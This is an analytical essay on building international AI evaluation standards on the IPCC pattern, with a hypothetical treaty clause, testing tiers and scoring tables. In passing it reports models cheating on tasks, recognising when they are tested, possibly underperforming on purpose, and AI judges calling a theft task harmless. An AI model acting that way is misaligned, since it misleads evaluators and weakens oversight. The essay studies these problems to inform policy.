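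Either panel could still help whoever writes the methods, for instance by reporting that scores on a benchmark no longer predict how well models do real work. The IPCC's working groups do something similar when they publish new global warming potentials.

### What is ready for a common standard

Reporting rules are the easiest to start with. Evaluators could report the exact model version, the harness and settings, the number of attempts and the margin of error, and keep full records of what the model did. The network's members already agree on most of this. Reporting these details would let readers see when two scores are not comparable, as with Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though it would not make the scores comparable.

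Tests made up of questions with one correct answer that a program can check are also fairly mature. After the first joint exercise, the three institutes' maths scores were within two points of each other. But these tests tend to be too easy for current models. The institutes acknowledged that their maths test was probably *saturated*, meaning it no longer separated the strongest models. A standard that takes years to agree could easily end up with questions that are too easy in the same way.

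Programming tasks with hidden tests could come next, if experienced engineers write the tasks from scratch, check them and keep them out of training data. OpenAI has called for benchmarks of this kind. Someone independent would still have to inspect the private tasks for everyone else.

AI models are not yet reliable enough to grade AI agents. In the other part of the third exercise, agents attempted tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages, and two AI judges decided whether they had behaved safely. The judges disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually more lenient. One task was to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified it as harmless.

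The human grades were also sometimes hard to interpret. Canada's institute found that agents given harmful tasks in Farsi often completed only part of them. Its analysts concluded that the agents were worse at using the tools in Farsi, which means the safety score partly measured a lack of ability. The analysts expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Agent tests, including time horizons for the strongest models, also need more work before anyone could base a legal duty on a single score. Evaluators disagree on the harness and have no settled way to treat cheating. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any sign that a model has recognised a test, but points out that a model can do so without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet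 know how to measure that.

*Uplift studies*, which compare people working with and without a model's help, measure more directly how much harm a model could help someone do. The network has so far left these studies to others, along with tests of how a model is inclined to behave. Its next guidance will focus on agents, which is probably the right priority. But a threshold also needs a rule for what to conclude from a score, and the network has not yet begun to write one.

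## Setting AI tests on the IPCC pattern: a worked design and its difficulties

Since at least 2023, researchers and politicians have called for an "IPCC for AI". Most of them want a panel that summarises research for governments, as the IPCC does in its scientific assessments. Far fewer have asked for a counterpart to the IPCC's inventory guidelines, under which experts would write AI test methods and a treaty would make them compulsory.

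### What people have proposed

*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a panel inspired by the IPCC. The group behind it included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The panel would start with fact-finding and avoid acquiring any power to regulate. It would rely on agreed metrics and do some measurement work itself by helping to produce them where none existed.

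Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, thought that no single report could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to most governments at once, so they recommended two. The United Nations would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, and independent scientists would write a narrower one each year on the risks of advanced AI. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, build consensus by drawing on lessons from the IPCC's history. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over the UN's own scientific panel, and The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls those negotiations arduous. All of these proposals concern only assessment, except for the metrics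 that Suleyman and colleagues wanted.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes separate bodies for assessment and rule-making. A commission would build expert consensus, and another organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The paper leaves open what procedure would make such standards both legitimate and effective. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), France's national AI commission wanted a World AI Organization that would define binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.

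Two treaty proposals from 2025 go further and assign the testing to technical bodies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes regulating every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Government AI safety institutes would set that amount, test the models and decide whether the risk was acceptable. If it wasn't, governments would have to make sure the developer paused its work. This would be quick, but it would give all three jobs to the same institutes.

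*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. A technical body would choose the test methods and could update them, but the treaty's main limit is on computing. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Test results would mainly help the body decide whether to change that limit, although the body could also order a pause if it saw worrying abilities while monitoring a training run.

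Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before the model is trained. That is a good reason for rules on training to limit computing instead. The difficulty matters less for rules on release, because by then evaluators have a finished model to test.

Neither of these treaties requires both acceptance by experts and agreement by the parties, as the Paris Agreement does for emissions inventories.

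### What the critics say

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, opposed the whole idea in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. It was responding to Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and it called the IPCC's reports "supposedly authoritative".

Ho and Pouget and their co-authors are more sympathetic to the idea, and their doubts are more practical. Ho and colleagues point out that 234 scientists drew on about 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment, while research on the risks of advanced AI is sparse. Without an established science, the experts would find it harder to resist political pressure. According to Pouget and colleagues, an IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions to reach a political compromise.

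That last criticism applies less to methodology reports, though the 2019 session in Kyoto showed that governments can still get the authors to change them.

### A hypothetical clause

The following text is invented. It combines the Paris Agreement's two-step formula with the Kyoto Protocol's rule on revisions.

*Hypothetical treaty on advanced AI, Article 5*

1. Each party shall require developers in its jurisdiction to test advanced models with methods accepted by the Expert Panel and agreed upon by the meeting of the parties.
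2. Each party shall prevent the release of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours until an independent auditor has approved its safeguards.
3. A revised method shall apply only in periods that the parties adopt after they have agreed to the revision.

The time horizon is METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete. The Expert Panel would follow the IPCC's procedure for methodology reports, and the meeting of the parties would then decide which parts of each report to make compulsory.

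The treaty itself need not contain the 24-hour limit. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) discusses framework conventions, in which states first accept loosely worded duties and specify them later in protocols. The parties could sign paragraph 1 and negotiate the limit afterwards.

The Panel's report would offer several levels of testing, as the IPCC's guidelines do for emissions.

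| Level | What evaluators do | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Run a common set of tasks with a standard harness and fixed instructions | All advanced models |
| Tier 2 | Repeat the test with the developer's own harness and settings | Those above 6 hours at Tier 1 |
| Tier 3 | Spend weeks on elicitation, including further training, with the model's safeguards switched off | Those above 12 hours at Tier 2 |
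| Appendix | Try out methods that are not ready for general use | Voluntary, with no effect on compliance |

Unlike the IPCC's tiers, these tiers would need a rule that the highest valid result counts. Better data can move an emissions estimate in either direction, but more elicitation usually raises a model's score. For example, OpenAI nearly tripled one of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by changing two settings. A developer that wanted to avoid the audit would therefore prefer to stop at Tier 1, which is why the table makes higher tiers compulsory as a model approaches the limit.

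The appendix could include tests in which one AI model grades another, because AI judges still disagree with human graders too often.

Suppose each period lasts two years, and in late 2027 the parties agree on the tests for 2028 and 2029. If the Panel accepts a better harness in June 2028, it can't count before 2030. Until then, a developer planning a release knows which test will apply to its model, and a government knows what it has promised.

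The rule would need an exception for leaked questions, because a model may have seen the answers in its training data. The Panel could replace these questions during a period with tasks of the same kind and difficulty. The Kyoto parties did something similar when they treated the IPCC's 2000 guidance as an elaboration of methods they had already agreed on.

### Three scoring rules, two verdicts

Suppose a company released GPT-5.6 Sol under this treaty without an audit. The table compares METR's three estimates of the model's time horizon, one for each way of scoring its cheating, with the limit.

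*Illustration: GPT-5.6 Sol against a 24-hour limit*

| Cheating counts as | METR's estimate | Verdict on the estimate | Verdict on the low end of the 95% interval | Verdict on the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | No breach | No breach (5 hours) | Breach (40 hours) |
| No result (discarded) | 71 hours | Breach | No breach (13 hours) | Breach (11,400 hours) |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Breach | METR gives no interval | METR gives no interval |

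By METR's estimates, the country complied under one scoring rule and broke the treaty under the other two, but the verdict also depends on the standard of proof. Reviewers who must be nearly certain that a model is over the limit would use the low end of the interval and find no breach in either of the first two rows. If the developer must instead show that its model is under the limit, reviewers would use the high end and find a breach in both.

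METR did not consider any of these figures robust, so a careful Panel might well put time horizons for the strongest models in the appendix for now. Even a better test would need a scoring rule and a standard of proof.

Experts are best placed to judge whether a particular attempt was cheating and how much each rule changes the scores. Whether cheating should count is a choice for governments, like the time horizon for methane. Experts can't settle it from the data because it depends on whether the treaty is meant to guard against hacking or, say, the automation of programming.

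The Panel should therefore set out the options and their effects, as the IPCC did for harvested wood, and the parties should choose among them before anyone has tested the models that the rule will cover. A government would still have some idea which rule suited its own companies, since it would know how often their current models cheat, but it would know less than after the results came in.

### Why recalculation does not help

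A limit set as a share of base-year emissions, as under the Kyoto Protocol, moves with the estimates if a new method changes both years in the same proportion. The hypothetical treaty instead sets a fixed limit on the time horizon, h:

h ≤ 24

If a new scoring rule multiplies h by k, the left side becomes kh and the right side stays at 24. For GPT-5.6 Sol, switching from counting cheating as failure to discarding it gives a k of 71/11.3, or about 6.3.

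AI evaluators have one advantage over inventory compilers, who can't go back and weigh the feed that cattle ate in 1990. If a developer has kept an old model, evaluators can test it again with the new method. They could then produce a consistent series of scores for successive models, but the parties still couldn't tell from those scores whether 24 hours was the right limit under the new method.

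The parties could try to restore the Kyoto arrangement by tying the limit to a reference model, for example by setting it at twice that model's time horizon. Suppose the reference model never cheats and so scores 12 hours under all three scoring rules. The limit is then always 24 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol still passes under one rule and fails under two. The effect of a new rule cancels out only if it changes both models' scores in the same proportion, but a rule on cheating has the largest effect on the model that cheats most.

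The parties would therefore have to decide on the limit again whenever they changed the scoring rule. That is a strong reason to keep the rule fixed within each period.

### What a shared method would offer

A test that governments agreed on would be more legitimate than one that a company writes for its own models, and a government would find it harder to dismiss a bad result from a test it had helped to approve. Pouget and colleagues argue that scientific rigour alone doesn't win political acceptance and that involving policymakers in the drafting helps, although it can slow the work and weaken the findings.

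Readers could also compare companies' scores without first checking which harness each had used. Ho and colleagues add that international standards save national regulators from working out safety rules themselves and reduce friction between countries with different rules.

A fixed test would also narrow disputes. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement that began international work on thresholds, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that existing definitions are still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. If a treaty banned "dangerous" models, reviewers would have to argue about what that meant. With an agreed test, they could ask whether the developer had run it correctly, much as the reviewers in Athens asked whether Greece had followed the inventory guidelines. Scher and colleagues note that treaties often use numerical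 limits for this reason. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons.

But a precise test may miss the danger it was meant to detect. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether *red lines*, thresholds that trigger a strong response, would work. One warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. A 24-hour limit on programming tasks has this problem, since a model could stay within it and still help someone make a weapon.

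Countries without a leading AI company may have the most to gain. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that their laws tend to regulate how people use AI, while the international debate on red lines is mostly about what models can do. Negotiators would therefore have little national practice to build on for the most severe dangers. An accepted methodology report would give these countries tests they could not easily write themselves, and they would have a say in which tests became compulsory.

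They would also depend heavily on that report. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* warns that the UN panel's work could become the only frame of reference for countries without their own AI research. A mistake in a standard test could spread the way a poor default emission factor does. If the treaty copied the IPCC's rule that at least one lead author should normally come from a developing country, those countries would have some chance to catch such mistakes before the Panel accepted the report.

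### Would the tests be out of date?

If AI tests took nine years to become compulsory, as the 2006 Guidelines did in developed countries, they would be useless by then. In eight months, leading models went from failing most SWE-Bench Pro tasks to solving most of them.

However, much of that delay came from waiting for the next round of reports, and an AI treaty could have shorter rounds. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to review computing thresholds every year or even every couple of months. Ho and colleagues suggest a standard-setting organisation could work with faster expert bodies.

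The shortest practical time for this procedure is probably close to two years. Two eight-week rounds of review alone take nearly four months, and more time is needed to agree on an outline, write the tests and hold two meetings of governments. The authors would have to include tasks far beyond the ability of current models so that the test still worked after two years. Such tasks are expensive to write, and even harder to check if nobody has solved them quickly.

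### Secret knowledge and missing literature

IPCC authors work mainly from published research, but much of the best information about AI models belongs to the companies that build them. Pouget and colleagues note that the international report led by Britain had no way to use confidential or classified data.

Companies might share more if the Panel protected their secrets, as Suleyman and colleagues wanted their panel to do. The Panel could also publish the scoring rules and the harness design but show the tasks only to several national institutes, which could inspect them. This would protect the tasks from leaks, and governments could still debate the rules openly. But outsiders could no longer check the tasks for faults.

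Where little research has been published, the Panel could produce some of the evidence itself, as the institutes' network has done in its joint exercises, and use the appendix for methods that aren't ready.

But the appendix could become a serious weakness. A government that wanted to protect a company could argue that an inconvenient test was immature, as Saudi Arabia did with the methods for oil and gas. With so little published research, the Panel would find that argument hard to refute. If the tests for the most dangerous abilities stayed in the appendix for years, the compulsory part of the report would cover only the easy questions.

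### The companies have the models

Compilers can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel statistics even if some factories won't give them data, but evaluators can't test a private model unless the developer gives them access.

The hypothetical treaty deals with part of this problem by making governments responsible for the companies in their territory. A government would have to pass a law requiring developers to allow the tests. Scholefield and colleagues want public bodies to have partial or full access to a model's internal workings, with tests at set points during development.

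Other governments would still have to trust the result. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, countries get no access to a model they did not train unless its owner agrees, and the technical body may give them only a summary of the tests. Article XIII of a similar draft, on the website for the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same rule. The rule protects companies and makes dangerous models harder to steal, but it also means that foreign reviewers couldn't recalculate a doubtful figure the way the Kyoto reviewers could.

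The treaty could partly solve this by treating any model as above the 24-hour limit if its developer refused access, much as Kyoto's adjustments worked against countries that could not document their figures. This would give companies a reason to cooperate, but it would not affect companies in countries that had not joined.

### A model may not try its best

A model that detects it is being tested might behave more safely than usual or perform worse than it could. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Righetti's view that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. But a low score suggests that a model is safe only if the model performed as well as it could.

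Evaluators at Tier 3 could disguise the tests, read the model's reasoning and train the model further on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. None of these steps would guarantee that the score reflects the model's full ability. Scholefield and colleagues point out that the UK AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. The treaty should therefore let a high score trigger the audit, and let a government demand one despite a low score if there is other evidence, such as an incident during development.

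That change would make the rule safer, but governments would then disagree over whether the other evidence was strong enough, which is the kind of argument a fixed test was meant to prevent.

### Every government's veto

If the parties decided by consensus, as they do under the climate treaties, one government could block a test that its leading company was likely to fail. The existing test would then stay in force, however outdated it was.

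The parties could vote instead. Under *Article III* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a council of 15 countries tries for 24 hours to reach consensus on changes to the technical rules, then decides by majority. Scher and colleagues instead propose a council that begins with only two members, the United States and China, each of which can veto any decision. Fewer governments would have to agree, but countries without a seat would have no vote on the rules.

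Majority voting would prevent a small group of governments from blocking every new test, but it would do less to restrain the United States or China. Scher and colleagues think no agreement could work without both countries, and their draft lets a country leave with 12 months' notice. Either could threaten to leave if it lost an important vote, so the other parties would probably seek its consent anyway. Countries can leave the climate treaties too, but an AI treaty would suffer more from losing a country where companies build many of the strongest models.

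### New tests by default

The parties could make adoption the default. For example, a test that the Panel had accepted could become compulsory after 90 days unless a third of the parties objected. Governments that wanted to stop it would have to find allies and object openly, instead of letting negotiations drag on.

There are partial precedents for easier technical changes. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a less demanding procedure for administrative and technical changes than for amendments. Their own draft goes further by letting the head of the technical body change the computing limits immediately when delay would be dangerous. The change expires after 30 days unless the council extends it.

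Under this variant, governments could be bound without really consenting. A large government would have specialists to read each new report within 90 days, but a small one might miss the deadline and be bound by a test that nobody in its ministry had examined. That would undermine one of the main reasons for having the parties approve tests. Governments would also put more pressure on the Panel, because its acceptance would nearly always be final. In 2019 they fought hard over the Refinement even though the Panel's acceptance alone did not make it compulsory.

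If new tests could take effect in the middle of a period, the treaty would also lose the protection in paragraph 3. A government that had accepted a 24-hour limit under one test could be in breach three months later under another. The parties could avoid this by letting new tests enter into force by default only at the start of the next period, though the default would then save less time.

### Fixed limits, changing tests

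Alternatively, the parties could fix the 24-hour limit and let the Panel update the tests whenever it liked. The Panel could then replace an easy or leaked test within weeks, without governments having to reopen the treaty.

Under this variant, the meaning of the limit could change. If the Panel began discarding attempts in which a model cheated, instead of counting them as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol's score would go from less than half the limit to nearly three times it without any vote by the parties. In practice the Panel would be setting the threshold, and governments would soon notice and try to control who sat on it.

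One safeguard would be to make the Panel run the old and new tests on the same models before each change. The change could take effect immediately if every model stayed on the same side of the limit, but the parties would have to decide whether to accept it if any model crossed. Most replacements of leaked tasks would probably pass this check, while a new rule on cheating would not. The check would be weaker if few of the models were close to the limit, because a change could then shift scores a lot without moving any model across it.
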